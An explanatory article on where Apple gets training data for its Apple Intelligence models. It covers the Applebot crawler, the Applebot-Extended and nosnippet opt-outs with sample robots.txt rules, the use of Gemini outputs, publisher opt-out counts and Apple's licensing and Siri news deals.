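# Apple's AI training data: the Applebot crawler, the Applebot-Extended opt-out and deals with publishers

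## Where Apple says its training data comes from

Apple trains its own AI models for Apple Intelligence, the set of generative AI features it announced in June 2024 for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Most public knowledge of the training data comes from Apple. The company lists four main kinds: material it licenses or buys, public datasets assembled by others, web pages gathered by its crawler, Applebot, and synthetic data, meaning text and images generated by AI models. It gives few quantities and names almost none of the publishers, datasets or websites involved. Since June 2024, website owners have been able to refuse AI training on pages that Applebot collects. The refusal covers only those pages, so anyone who owns published work has a reason to ask how Apple obtained it.

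### One fetched page, three uses

Apple's models are foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses, such as summarizing an email and drafting the reply. Most of the learning happens in a long first stage called pre-training. The developer breaks a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts each next token a little better. A shorter stage, post-training, then teaches it to follow instructions. The finished model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training pages, but it does not store them as files, so removing an article from the model is much harder than removing it from a search index.

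A web crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, usually by following links from one to the next. Site owners use a text file called robots.txt to specify what each crawler may fetch. The file cannot block crawlers, so compliance is voluntary. Apple says that Applebot follows robots.txt in its general search crawls.

Apple's support page for its crawler, as of June 2026, describes three uses for the pages Applebot collects. If a local newspaper reports that a bridge has closed, Apple can index the story so that Siri, Safari or Spotlight (the search box built into Apple's devices) can link to it in search results. Apple can also train a model on the story, which becomes a few hundred tokens among trillions and brings the newspaper no readers. The third use is retrieval, in which a model that has already finished training uses the current story to answer someone who asks Siri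 the next morning whether the bridge is open. That answer may include a link to the newspaper. Apple offers separate controls over training and retrieval, and a site that refuses both can stay in the search results.

### The sources Apple names

*Datasets used for Apple's generative AI systems and services* (Apple, 2026), a page dated January 1, 2026, has the fullest list of sources. A California law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect that day. It requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data on their websites, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). Apple doesn't mention the law there, but the page's headings closely follow the law's requirements as listed by another firm, Goodwin (2025), including licensing status, personal information, cleaning, synthetic data and collection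 dates.

Under those headings, Apple lists publicly available data (including Applebot's crawl), data "licensed or purchased from third parties", open-sourced data, data from user studies, and synthetic data. The only figure it gives is "trillions of individual data points", which it does not break down by source. Apple says it has collected text for training since 2018 and images since 2020, and that it is still collecting data. It does not name any licensor, dataset or website there.

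In the entry on copyright, Apple acknowledges that its datasets include material "subject to intellectual property rights", and gives as examples data licensed directly to Apple and data under open-source licenses. It does not say how much of the crawled data has neither kind of license. Copyright automatically covers most original writing on the web, so the unlicensed share is presumably large.

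The page would be hard to fault under the California law, which requires only "high-level" information. Warrington Parker, of the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the law doesn't define the term or provide a compliance mechanism. The European Union's AI Act separately requires publication of a summary of training content. Apple's page doesn't mention that Act or indicate whether Apple has published such a summary, so a European rightsholder cannot assume the page is one.

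Apple says in nearly all of these documents that it does not train its foundation models on users' private personal data or on their interactions with its products. It may, however, collect aggregate trends from users who opt in to sharing device analytics, including trends in the content that Apple Intelligence processes, and use them to improve the features. "Private" also does not cover what people have put on the open web. On a page about privacy rights, Apple says that it leaves out websites that aggregate large amounts of personal data and filters out items such as credit card numbers. It also lets people object to the crawling of particular web addresses that contain their personal data, such as a blog.

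Apple also says there that Applebot does not crawl sites that require a login or sit behind a paywall. This seems inconsistent with Applebot's support page, where Apple tells publishers how to label paywalled pages. The label keeps their content out of AI-generated answers, but Apple says the pages can still appear in search results. For training, Apple refers these publishers to the ordinary opt-out, which would be unnecessary if Applebot never obtained the text. Some publishers let crawlers read articles that human visitors must pay for, and Apple may have these publishers in mind. A publisher with a paywall should probably not rely on Apple's general statement about paywalls alone.

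### What the technical reports add

Apple has published two long technical reports on its models: *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* in July 2024 and *Tech Report 2025* (Apple, 2025) a year later. Both cover a small model that runs on the device and a larger one that runs on Apple's servers. For the third generation, in June 2026, Apple has so far published only a research post, with one paragraph on the training data.

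| | 2024 report | 2025 report | June 2026 post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text for the server model | 6.3 trillion tokens in the main stage, 1.1 trillion in later stages | 13.4 trillion tokens in the main stage | No figure |
| Applebot's crawl | No page count | "Hundreds of billions of pages" | Publicly available information; Applebot not named |
| Images | Text models only | Over 10 billion image-text pairs from the web, plus 175 million web documents containing over 550 million images | No figure |
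| Licensed material | A "limited amount" from publishers | Publishers' data, books and images | "Licensed or purchased" data |
| Public datasets | Unnamed | Unnamed, including one with 294 million images | Unnamed |

The "hundreds of billions" of pages in Apple's 2025 report are probably pages that Applebot gathered before filtering removed most of them. If the report's 13.4 trillion tokens came from even 200 billion pages, each page would supply only 67 tokens, or about fifty words. It is possible, but less likely, that Apple keeps very little of each page. Apple does not say how many pages remained after filtering. A site owner can see from server logs that Applebot visited, but not whether Apple trained on what it took.

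The first report describes the filtering most clearly. Apple extracts the main text of each page, partly with the reader mode from its Safari browser. It removes profanity, unsafe material and some kinds of personal information, then near-duplicates and low-quality pages. It then drops documents that overlap with any of 811 common test sets, to keep test answers out of the training data. By 2025 Apple had concluded that its cruder rules threw away good text, and it moved toward filters that are AI models. It had also improved how Applebot reads modern sites. The crawler now loads pages in full, runs their scripts and simulates a visitor's interactions, so it may be able to collect text that appears only after a click.

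Licensed text has a small but targeted role. In 2024 Apple left it out of the main training stage and added it in the later ones, where Apple also gave the bulk web crawl less weight. Apple explains that publishers' data is a natural source of long, high-quality documents. In 2025 it used licensed books similarly, to train the models on passages of up to 65,000 tokens. Apple doesn't name a publisher or a price in either report.

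Apple lists synthetic data as a separate source, but some of it is based on other people's web pages. To build math and coding exercises, Apple rewrote "a large amount of web corpus" and generated answers to go with it. It also took images from the crawl and tables from public websites and had a model write questions and answers about them. Apple doesn't say in the reports how much of the synthetic data is based on web material.

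In April 2024, Apple released OpenELM, a family of small open models for research. The accompanying paper, *OpenELM* (2024), lists the four public datasets used to train them: RefinedWeb, the Pile, RedPajama and Dolma, for a total of about 1.8 trillion tokens. Apple's reports on the models in its products contain no such list.

Apple has been giving less detail since then. In the June 2026 post, Apple promised a technical report "later this summer", but searches in early December 2026 found no such report. In October, the engineer and writer Julien Simon noted in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (2026) that Apple had not published a model card, the standard page of facts about a model, for the larger of its two new on-device models. He assembled one himself from outside measurements.

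### From search crawler to AI answers

Applebot is much older than Apple Intelligence. In November 2014, a developer named Jan Moesen noticed it visiting from a block of internet addresses that Apple owns. Apple confirmed in May 2015 that it ran the crawler for Siri and Spotlight.

Nine years later, Apple's description of Applebot had hardly changed. As of April 20, 2024, its support page stated that "Products like Siri and Spotlight Suggestions use Applebot" and did not mention training. According to dates Apple gave in 2026, the company had by then been collecting text for training for about six years. It has not said how much of that early text came from Applebot.

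Apple first stated clearly where its training data came from on June 10, 2024, in a research post published the day it announced Apple Intelligence. It said that it trained its foundation models on licensed data and on public data collected by Applebot, and that publishers could opt out. The opt-out uses Applebot-Extended, a name that Apple introduced that month for publishers to list in robots.txt. The announced models already existed, so Apple must have trained them on at least some pages whose owners had never had this choice. Before June 2024, owners who objected could only block Applebot altogether, which meant giving up their place in Apple's search results, and they would have had little reason to think of doing so.

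In April 2025 Apple rewrote the support page to explain how the crawler and the opt-out relate. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Updates Applebot Docs* (2025) quotes the new text, including the sentence that Applebot's data "may also be used to help train Apple foundation models". When Apple revised the page again on June 8, 2026, the marketing trade site PPC Land (2026) quoted the same sentence and mistakenly called the language new, though it was more than thirteen months old. A publisher who dates Apple's notice of training from June 2026 has the wrong year, which could matter in a dispute over when the publisher should have known.

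In June 2026, Apple added a passage about retrieval, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, which says it may give crawled pages to its AI models as "additional context and up-to-date content" while they write answers. Apple extended an existing page-level tag, nosnippet, so that publishers could refuse this use too. It made the change on the day of its developer conference keynote, but Search Engine Journal found links to sources mentioned only on the support page, not in either press release. Those links are the main benefit publishers get in return for retrieval, and Apple says answers "may include" them.

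Apple updated the page again in early September, adding that it ignores Applebot-Extended rules when ranking search results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Site Rules For Applebot-Extended Are Not Considered In Ranking For Search* (2026).

### Google's part in the 2026 models

Apple's reports up to 2025 describe models trained on data Apple had chosen. That changed with the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, which "will be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology", according to the *Joint statement from Google and Apple* that Google (2026) published on January 12, 2026.

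Apple was vaguer in June, when its research post described the five new models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" without mentioning Gemini. At a press session the same day as the post, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that four of the models were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Craig Federighi, the head of software, said at the same session that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026).

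The two remarks are compatible. Subramanya's describes distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student is a separate model that can run without the teacher. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes the new Apple models as distilled from Gemini models that Apple has not specified.

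Apple had already used distillation in 2025, when it made the teacher for its on-device model by enlarging an earlier version of the same model. Whatever that teacher passed on therefore came from data Apple had selected. Google selected Gemini's training data, under its own crawling rules and deals with publishers. If Gemini's outputs are now part of Apple's training data, Google has in effect chosen some of what Apple's models learn from. This is an inference, as neither company has put it that way, and neither the joint statement nor Apple's post describes the data behind those outputs.

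Google's share could also be larger than Subramanya's remark suggests. "Based on" might mean that Apple started from a Gemini model's parameters as well as its outputs. Apple says that all its new models "shared a common initial foundation" but doesn't say where it came from. Outside testing has not settled this. Simon found that the larger on-device model splits text using the same 262,144-token vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, and calls this the one part of Google's contribution that an outsider can measure. The shared vocabulary is good evidence of shared engineering but very weak evidence about training data.

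Apple says in its documentation that it uses Applebot-Extended only to decide what to do with data that Applebot itself has crawled. This does not support PPC Land's claim that publishers who disallow Applebot-Extended opt out of "that entire pipeline", Gemini included. A newspaper that refused Apple in 2024 but never refused Google could still influence Apple's models through whatever Gemini learned from its pages.

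## How to keep a website out of Apple's models and AI answers

Apple's controls over crawling, AI training and AI-generated answers work independently, so a newspaper's reporting can still appear in Siri's answers after it opts out of training. Website owners first have to decide which uses to refuse and whether refusing is worth any loss of search visibility. The table lists Apple's documented rules.

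| Use to refuse | Rule | Cost in Apple's search | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All crawling | In robots.txt, `User-agent: Applebot`, then `Disallow: /` | The site gives up its place in Spotlight, Siri and Safari results | Possibly, use of pages Apple already holds |
| Training | In robots.txt, `User-agent: Applebot-Extended`, then `Disallow: /` | None | Search and AI answers |
| AI answers | A nosnippet tag or header on each page | Results show only the page's title | Search and training |
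| AI answers, for paid pages | `"isAccessibleForFree": false` in each page's structured data | None that Apple mentions | Search and training |

### The rules in detail

A site's robots.txt file is at an address such as example.com/robots.txt. Each group of rules starts with a User-agent line, which names a crawler, then lists the paths that crawler should leave alone. A single slash covers the whole site. A magazine that wrote `Disallow: /fiction/` under Applebot-Extended would refuse training on its short stories but allow it on everything else.

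Applebot does all the crawling. Apple then checks the robots.txt rules for Applebot-Extended, which is not a separate crawler, to decide whether it may train on what Applebot collected. Refusing training therefore doesn't affect search, because Apple can still index the page.

Disallowing Applebot itself is a much bigger step, and an owner who objects only to training has little reason to take it. An owner who blocks Applebot should also disallow Applebot-Extended, because Apple may still hold pages from earlier visits. Tags added after the block won't help, since Applebot has to fetch a page to read them.

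The nosnippet tag goes in the head of a page's HTML:

```
<meta name="applebot" content="nosnippet">
```

With `robots` in place of `applebot`, the tag applies to every crawler that supports it, including Google's, and the page loses its description there too. PDFs and images have no HTML head, so for those the server sends the instruction as an HTTP header, a line that accompanies the file:

```
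X-Robots-Tag: applebot: nosnippet
```

As of June 2026, several sample tags on Apple's page contained curly quotation marks, which HTML does not treat as quotation marks, so typing the tag is safer than pasting it. A related tag, noindex, removes a page from Spotlight and Siri Suggestions, but Apple doesn't say that it prevents training.

The paywall marker, isAccessibleForFree, comes from schema.org, a shared vocabulary that sites use to describe their pages to search engines. Apple supports it only for whole pages, not for individual sections. Apple doesn't say that the marker removes a page's description from search results, so for a page that really is behind a paywall, it is probably a better choice than nosnippet.

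### A worked example

Suppose a local newspaper wants to appear in Siri and Spotlight, refuses training, and wants its paid articles kept out of AI answers. Its robots.txt could read:

```
User-agent: Applebot
Disallow: /account/

User-agent: Applebot-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The first group lets Applebot fetch everything except readers' account pages. The second refuses training on the whole site. Free articles need no tag. Each paid article carries a block like this one:

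```
<script type="application/ld+json">
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "NewsArticle",
  "headline": "Who skipped the bridge inspections?",
  "isAccessibleForFree": false
}
</script>
```

The first example is a free article, a short report that the bridge has closed. Applebot fetches it, and Apple can list it in Spotlight, Siri and Safari with a title and description. When someone asks Siri whether the bridge is open, Apple can give the report to the model that writes the answer, and the answer may link to the newspaper. The second group in robots.txt should stop Apple from including the report when it next gathers training data.

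The paid article is an investigation into the missed inspections, and how much of it Applebot gets depends on the newspaper's server. If the server sends crawlers only the opening paragraphs, Apple has nothing more to index or train on. If it sends the full text, so that people can find the article by searching for a name in the twelfth paragraph, the newspaper needs the marker to keep the article out of Siri's answers and the robots.txt group to keep it out of training. If a web developer deleted that group during a redesign, the article would become available for training, but the marker would still keep it out of answers.

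Siri can still draw on any free summary of the investigation that the newspaper runs. If subscribers can download the print edition as a PDF, the marker can't go inside the file, so the newspaper has to send the nosnippet header with it or keep it behind a login.

### Common mistakes

Applebot-Extended never requests a page, so its name does not appear in server logs, and the opt-out does not change the logs. Some online guides get this wrong. AI Crawler Check recommends settings for the web servers Nginx and Apache that return an error to any visitor using the name Applebot-Extended. Apple's crawler never uses that name, so the settings do nothing. The same guide suggests a "noindex, nofollow" tag addressed to all crawlers, which would remove the page from Google's search results as well as Apple's.

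Apple's sample rule for Applebot-Extended disallows only a directory named /private/, so an owner who copies it unchanged leaves every other page open to training. The logs won't show this mistake, so the owner has to open the live robots.txt file in a browser and read it. This is a good idea on WordPress sites in any case, because WordPress generates the file automatically, which the Apple news site Six Colors (2024) found made adding the rule slightly more confusing. Each subdomain also needs its own file, so a rule at example.com does not cover blog.example.com (specification.website, *robots.txt for AI crawlers*).

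If a site's robots.txt file mentions Googlebot, Google's search crawler, but not Applebot, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot. Blocking Googlebot from such a site's archive therefore blocks Applebot too, and the owner may notice only that old articles don't appear in Spotlight. Apple does not say whether this fallback also applies to Applebot-Extended. PPC Land says it doesn't, which is plausible, but a site can avoid the uncertainty by adding an explicit rule for Applebot-Extended.

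Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler that has its own group of rules ignores the group for all crawlers, which is marked with an asterisk. In Apple's example, though, Applebot follows both groups. Apple's documentation doesn't make clear which rule applies if a site owner disallows everything under the asterisk but makes an exception for Applebot. If Applebot doesn't appear in the site's logs, that would suggest the exception has failed.

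Some sites block crawlers through Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, rather than in robots.txt. In September 2026, Cloudflare introduced a new way to refuse training, which its *Have it both ways* (2026) presents as part of a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The setting to choose is "Disallow AI Training". *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) warns that the "Block" setting for training also stops Applebot, Googlebot and Bing's crawler from collecting pages for search. If a site used "Block", Applebot would probably disappear from its logs first, and its pages would disappear from Siri some time later.

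### Checking that a visitor is Applebot

Any program can use the name Applebot when it requests a page. An owner who sees "Applebot" in a disallowed directory should check the visitor's internet address before blaming Apple. The check takes two commands, shown here with the address from Apple's own example:

```
host 17.58.101.179
host 17-58-101-179.applebot.apple.com
```

The first command is a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the name attached to an IP address. For a real Applebot visit, the name ends in applebot.apple.com. The second command looks up that name and should return the original address. Both steps are necessary because whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, but only Apple can make a name under apple.com point to that address.

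Apple also publishes a list of Applebot's address ranges, which is easier to use in an automated filter but less reliable. PPC Land found that Apple's own example address lies outside every range on the list. In August 2026 the list nearly tripled, from 2,400 addresses to 7,056. A firewall that admits only listed addresses, or that has an old copy of the list, could block the real crawler, and the site could lose its place in search.

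Podcast publishers may also see visits from iTMS, another Apple crawler that can pass the same DNS test. It visits only URLs associated with shows registered on Apple Podcasts. It does not follow robots.txt, so its visits to blocked pages are not evidence that Applebot is ignoring the site's rules.

### What the opt-out cannot do

Apple treats a site as open to training unless its owner opts out. Only someone who controls the site can add the opt-out rule, so a freelance writer whose essays appear in a magazine depends on the magazine to add it.

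Nobody outside Apple can check whether it honors an opt-out. Server logs don't help, and Apple offers site owners no tool like Google's Search Console, nor one that shows which pages it trained on. If an Apple model reproduced a paragraph from a site that had opted out, that alone wouldn't prove a breach, because Apple could have taken the text before the site opted out or from a copy elsewhere.

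A publisher's robots.txt applies only to its own site, which leaves a large gap in practice for copies elsewhere. When two hundred newspaper sites run a news agency's story, the agency's robots.txt covers none of those copies, nor does it cover an article that someone has pasted into a forum. Datasets that other organizations assembled also fall outside the rule, since it governs only what Applebot fetches.

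Apple's page does not cover models that Apple has already trained. Fox says of AI developers in general that a refusal affects only future training, and nothing Apple has published suggests that it retrains or withdraws a model when a site opts out. It is also unclear what happens to pages that Applebot fetched before the owner added the rule. Apple says it uses Applebot-Extended to decide how to use crawled data, so it could check a site's current rules each time it prepares a new model. It could equally apply the rules in force on the day of the crawl. Apple should clarify which rules it applies, which is especially important for a site with a twenty-year archive.

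Apple offers the opt-out for its "general purpose foundation models" and doesn't say whether the opt-out also covers narrower models, such as those that rank search results.

### Personal data on other people's sites

The one option for people who don't control a site is to object to the crawling of their personal data. Apple takes these objections through its Apple Intelligence Privacy Enquiries form and requires the specific web addresses, so a general request to remove someone's name from the training data would not be enough.

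Apple may refuse a request where it has a lawful basis, such as when the information on a page relates to someone else. It may also refuse requests that would infringe other people's rights, or that are frivolous or extremely impractical. A news report that names six people is a harder case than a person's own blog, and Apple gives no guidance on it. Apple also doesn't say whether a successful objection removes a page it has already collected.

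The form is for privacy requests, not copyright complaints, so a novelist who finds a pirated chapter of their book on a forum would have to pursue the forum or Apple by other means.

### The opt-out in European law

In the European Union, a refusal in robots.txt can have legal force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, on works the user can lawfully access. The permission covers commercial use but does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right, for example by machine-readable means for content published online. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A European publisher who does nothing therefore probably leaves the permission in place, and a rule against Applebot-Extended is good evidence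 that the publisher has withdrawn it for Apple.

Article 4 does not require publishers to use a name chosen by the developer. A publisher who reserved its rights in some other machine-readable form could argue that this bound Apple too, even before Applebot-Extended existed. Apple documents only its own method and does not say whether it looks for others. Adding Apple's two-line rule is safer than relying on this argument, but the argument could matter in a dispute over older crawling. In March 2026, Czech publishers acted together under the directive by adopting a common robots.txt scheme that treats training crawlers and retrieval crawlers separately, according to PPC Land (2026).

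The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), its signatories commit to respect sites' machine-readable preferences and include most of the largest American and European model developers. A publisher who wants to hold Apple to the code would first need to check whether Apple has signed it.

### Refusing Google as well

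Refusing Apple has no effect on Google's training. Google has its own name for robots.txt, Google-Extended, and a site that objects to both companies needs a group for each:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

This rule covers more than Apple's. It opts a site out of both the training of future Gemini models and the use of its pages in answers from the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses. Google describes no way to refuse training while still allowing pages to be used in those answers (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). The rule doesn't affect Google Search, whose AI features have a separate opt-out in Search Console. Apple used Gemini's outputs to refine its 2026 models, so a publisher that wants to limit this indirect use of its pages has to opt out with Google too. Opting out affects only later versions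 of Gemini.

On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and an Anthropic engineer announced plans to support a single training opt-out called `__usage_ai-training`. Apple is not among the companies behind it. Microsoft will start on February 1, 2027, and Google aims for early 2027, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Cooper notes that the proposal is not an official internet standard, though adoption by companies of this size might make it one in practice. Site owners can add the new group now, but they should keep their existing rules too. Unless Apple adopts the shared name, replacing the Applebot-Extended group with the new one will reopen a site to Apple's training.

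## Who has opted out, and what Apple has offered to pay

Most websites have not used Apple's training opt-out, but many large news publishers have. At least three that opted out in 2024 (The Atlantic, Condé Nast and the owner of USA Today) now sell Apple their reporting for use in Siri's answers. Publishers that want to sell their text have a reason to opt out, since few buyers will pay for text they can take for free.

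### The first sites to refuse

Robots.txt files are public, so anyone can check whether a site has opted out. In August 2024, less than three months after Apple introduced Applebot-Extended, WIRED checked some of the biggest sites. Those that had opted out included Facebook, Instagram, Craigslist, Tumblr, The New York Times, the Financial Times and Vox Media, as well as The Atlantic, Condé Nast and the USA Today network, according to The Decoder's *Major websites block Apple's AI*. Some coverage overstated the opt-outs. Futurism, for example, wrote that the sites were blocking Apple's web crawler, when they had only refused to let Apple use their content for AI training.

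AppleInsider reported that WIRED cited two studies that found only about 6 to 7 percent of high-traffic websites were blocking Applebot-Extended. PPC Land attributes the studies to Originality AI, which makes a detector for AI-written text, and Dark Visitors, which tracked AI crawlers.

News sites opted out far more often. Data journalist Ben Welsh's archive collects the robots.txt files of more than 1,100 news publishers twice a day, according to his description quoted in beSpacific's *Who blocks OpenAI, Google AI and Common Crawl?*. Welsh told WIRED that about a quarter of the sites in his sample, 294 of 1,167, were blocking Applebot-Extended. The sites were mostly American and in English. In the same sample, 53 percent blocked OpenAI's crawler and nearly 43 percent blocked Google-Extended, according to Coinlive's *Rising Opt-Out Trend Among Major Publishers*. Apple's opt-out was the newest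 of the three by about nine months, which probably explains part of the gap. Welsh saw the number of sites blocking Applebot-Extended rising gradually.

### Why the current counts disagree

The best recent figures come from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, which scans major news publishers' sites around the world every month. Its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 29.5 percent of about 500 publishers refuse Applebot-Extended for their whole site. Nearly the same share refuse Google-Extended, and a noticeably larger share refuse GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler.

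BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* gives a much higher figure, 61 percent. BuzzStream, which sells software to public relations firms, looked only at the 50 most visited news sites in each of two countries, the United States and Britain. At the low end, Known Agents' *What is Applebot-Extended?* puts the share at 20 percent of the top websites it tracks, which are not all news sites.

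| Count | Sample | Applebot-Extended | GPTBot | Google-Extended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welsh, August 2024 | 1,167 news sites, mostly American | 25% | 53% | 43% |
| BuzzStream, 2025 | About 100 top US and UK news sites | 61% | 62% | 46% |
| IPTC, 2026 | About 500 news publishers worldwide | 29.5% | 38.1% | 29.9% |
| Known Agents, undated | Top websites of all kinds | 20% have a rule | Not given | Not given |

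Most of the gap between BuzzStream's and the IPTC's figures comes from publishers that block no AI crawlers at all. They make up 51 percent of the IPTC's list but only 18 percent of BuzzStream's. Most publishers that block at least one refuse Apple, about 60 percent in the IPTC's data and about 74 percent in BuzzStream's.

The surveys also count different things. Known Agents counts sites that "have robots.txt rules" for Applebot-Extended, including a magazine that blocks it only from fiction pages and a site that names it in order to allow it. The IPTC counts only sites whose rules block the top-level address, so it excludes both.

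The IPTC's method, by contrast, appears to overcount refusals by including sites that block every crawler with an asterisk and never mention Apple. About 5 percent of its publishers disallow even ViennaTinyBot, an obscure crawler, presumably through such blanket rules. The share that has deliberately refused Apple could therefore be closer to 24 percent.

No two rows of the table cover the same sites, so the figures of 25 percent in 2024, then 61 percent, then 29.5 percent don't show a trend. The number of refusals has very likely grown since 2024, but it's unclear by how much.

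### Licensing for training

While these publishers were deciding whether to refuse, Apple was buying some training material. The evidence for the reported deals varies a good deal.

| Arrangement | Use | Status | Who has confirmed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutterstock, soon after late 2022 | Images, video and music for training | Reportedly signed | Neither party; one unnamed person described it |
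| Defined.ai, by April 2024 | AI data of an unstated kind | Supplying Apple | Defined.ai's chief executive |
| Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC, December 2023 | News archives for AI development | Talks only, on the public evidence | Nobody |
| Unnamed publishers, before August 2026 | Rights that included AI training | Reportedly signed | Apple, but only that it licensed some publishers' data |
| 21 named news organizations, November 2026 | Siri's answers | Signed | Apple and at least one publisher |

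In talks with news publishers, Apple floated multiyear deals worth at least $50 million for archives of news articles, according to Reuters' *Apple explores AI deals with news publishers* (2023), which summarized a December 2023 New York Times report. The wording leaves it unclear whether $50 million was the price of each deal or of all of them together.

Some publishers had serious objections because they thought Apple wanted very broad rights to their archives for the money, and because they would have been legally liable for Apple's use of the material, according to The Decoder's *Apple woos publishers with $50 million deals for AI training content*. The second objection seems especially strong to me, because a magazine might have been liable for Apple's training on an essay that its freelance author had never let it resell.

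MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Partner With Major Publishers to Train AI* noted that Apple had also been vague about how it would apply generative AI to news. Publishers therefore could not tell whether they would be supplying a competitor.

Other publishers were more optimistic, because Apple had asked permission when its rivals had not. They may have given Apple too much credit, since it had already been collecting text for training for about five years.

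Nobody has announced a deal from those talks. According to MacRumors (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Apple had earlier signed agreements that included AI training rights. This fits Apple's 2024 technical report, which mentions a limited amount of publishers' data, but neither names the publishers.

Reuters' *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* (2024) drew on interviews with more than 30 people, one of whom said that Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon had each struck agreements to train on hundreds of millions of Shutterstock's images, videos and music files. Shutterstock's chief financial officer, Jarrod Yahes, said its deals with big technology companies started at $25 million to $50 million each and that most had since grown. He would not discuss individual contracts, and Apple declined to comment, so what Apple paid is unknown.

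### What the prices mean for a small seller

Defined.ai, a data broker in Seattle, is the only seller in the investigation that named Apple as a customer. Its chief executive, Daniela Braga, told Reuters that the going rates across the market were $1 to $2 per image, $2 to $4 per short video, $100 to $300 per hour of longer film, and a tenth of a cent per word of text. Apple may have paid more or less than these rates.

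Big image libraries sold for much less per item. Freepik, a Shutterstock competitor, got 2 to 4 cents an image from two large technology companies. Shutterstock's starting range works out to roughly 3 to 25 cents a file, depending on how many hundreds of millions of files each deal covered.

At Braga's rate for text, a 90,000-word novel would bring in $90. A local newspaper with 20,000 articles of 500 words each would get $10,000, before the broker took its share. Apple could have bought 50 billion words for $50 million, or 100 million such articles, which is far more than a magazine group like Condé Nast can have published. If the Times' figure is right, Apple was prepared to value well-known archives on some other basis, so the figure is a poor guide to what a small publisher's archive is worth.

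### The Siri AI deals

Apple's largest public agreements with publishers cover retrieval. On November 30, 2026, Apple announced commercial partnerships that bring "past and real-time reporting" into the answers of Siri AI, the new conversational version of Siri. The 21 organizations it named include the BBC, CNN, The Guardian, The Washington Post, Hearst and Newsmax. The announcement doesn't mention training or give a price. The Associated Press confirmed its agreement the same day in *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, also without giving terms.

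The known payment details come from unnamed sources. Apple will pay publishers from a set-aside pool based on how much it uses their content, according to The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*, which cites two people familiar with the deals. In August, the Journal's sources described a similar plan and a possible nine-figure budget, 9to5Mac reported. If the budget were $100 million, the lowest nine-figure amount, an equal split among the 21 named organizations would give each a little under $5 million. But the actual payments will be unequal, Apple plans to add more partners, and the reports don't specify how many years the budget would cover.

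TechRepublic's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI Content* points out that AI companies more commonly pay publishers a guaranteed fee for broad access. Under Apple's plan, the publisher carries more of the risk, because it earns little if few people ask Siri about the news. Siri AI is still in beta, and Apple doesn't yet offer it on iPhones or iPads in the European Union, so a publisher whose readers are mostly there would probably earn very little at first.

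Payment by use also depends on how Apple counts uses, which it hasn't explained publicly. In an early test on the day of the announcement, Scire (2026), in *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, asked Siri AI for the weekend's news and got three top stories with no links to sources. A question about Boston produced links to the homepages of The Boston Globe and two local television stations, none of which were on Apple's list of partners. This was one person's trial of a beta product, but it suggests that Apple will go on using material from publishers it doesn't pay. Publishers outside the program who object to this need the nosnippet tag.

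### Opt-out or permission

The New York Times told WIRED in 2024 that copyright owners should not have to opt out of theft. It said that its terms forbid commercial use of its work without written permission, and that copyright applies whether or not a site blocks crawlers. Apple said in the June 2024 statement quoted by 9to5Mac that publishers "have the option to opt out" of training.

Who is right under American law depends largely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. In practice, most publishers are subject to the default, which lets Apple train on their work unless they opt out. About 70 percent of the IPTC's publishers have not refused Apple, even though these are major news organizations, many with lawyers and web developers. Some may be happy for Apple to train on their work, but others have probably never considered it. The owner of a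 small blog is even less likely to have heard of Applebot-Extended, so it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who hasn't opted out has consented.

Technology companies argue that their models would cost too much to build if they couldn't use web pages for free, Reuters reported. This is partly right, since nobody could negotiate with the owner of every site in a crawl of billions of pages. But cost doesn't explain why a company that can pay Shutterstock and Condé Nast should pay nothing to everyone else.

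In May 2025 The New York Times licensed its journalism to Amazon for uses that include AI training. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year. The Times objects to AI companies using its work without permission or payment, and it has continued to sue OpenAI and Microsoft over this.

### Blocking in order to bargain

Some publishers block an AI company's crawlers until the company pays. Vox Media's policy in 2024 was to block Applebot-Extended and similar tools unless it had a partnership with the company concerned, according to Coinlive. Condé Nast blocked OpenAI's crawlers, then unblocked them after signing a deal with OpenAI in August 2024. It was refusing Apple that month but is now one of Apple's partners.

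It's less clear that the blocking led Apple to negotiate. The Decoder wrote that it was forcing Apple to do so, but Apple's reported talks with Condé Nast began six months before Applebot-Extended existed. As far as anyone has disclosed, the 2026 deals are for Siri's answers, which opting out of training doesn't restrict. Apple also had its own reason to want reliable news. According to MacRumors, its AI-generated notification summaries had produced false headlines, and Apple withdrew them for news for more than a year.

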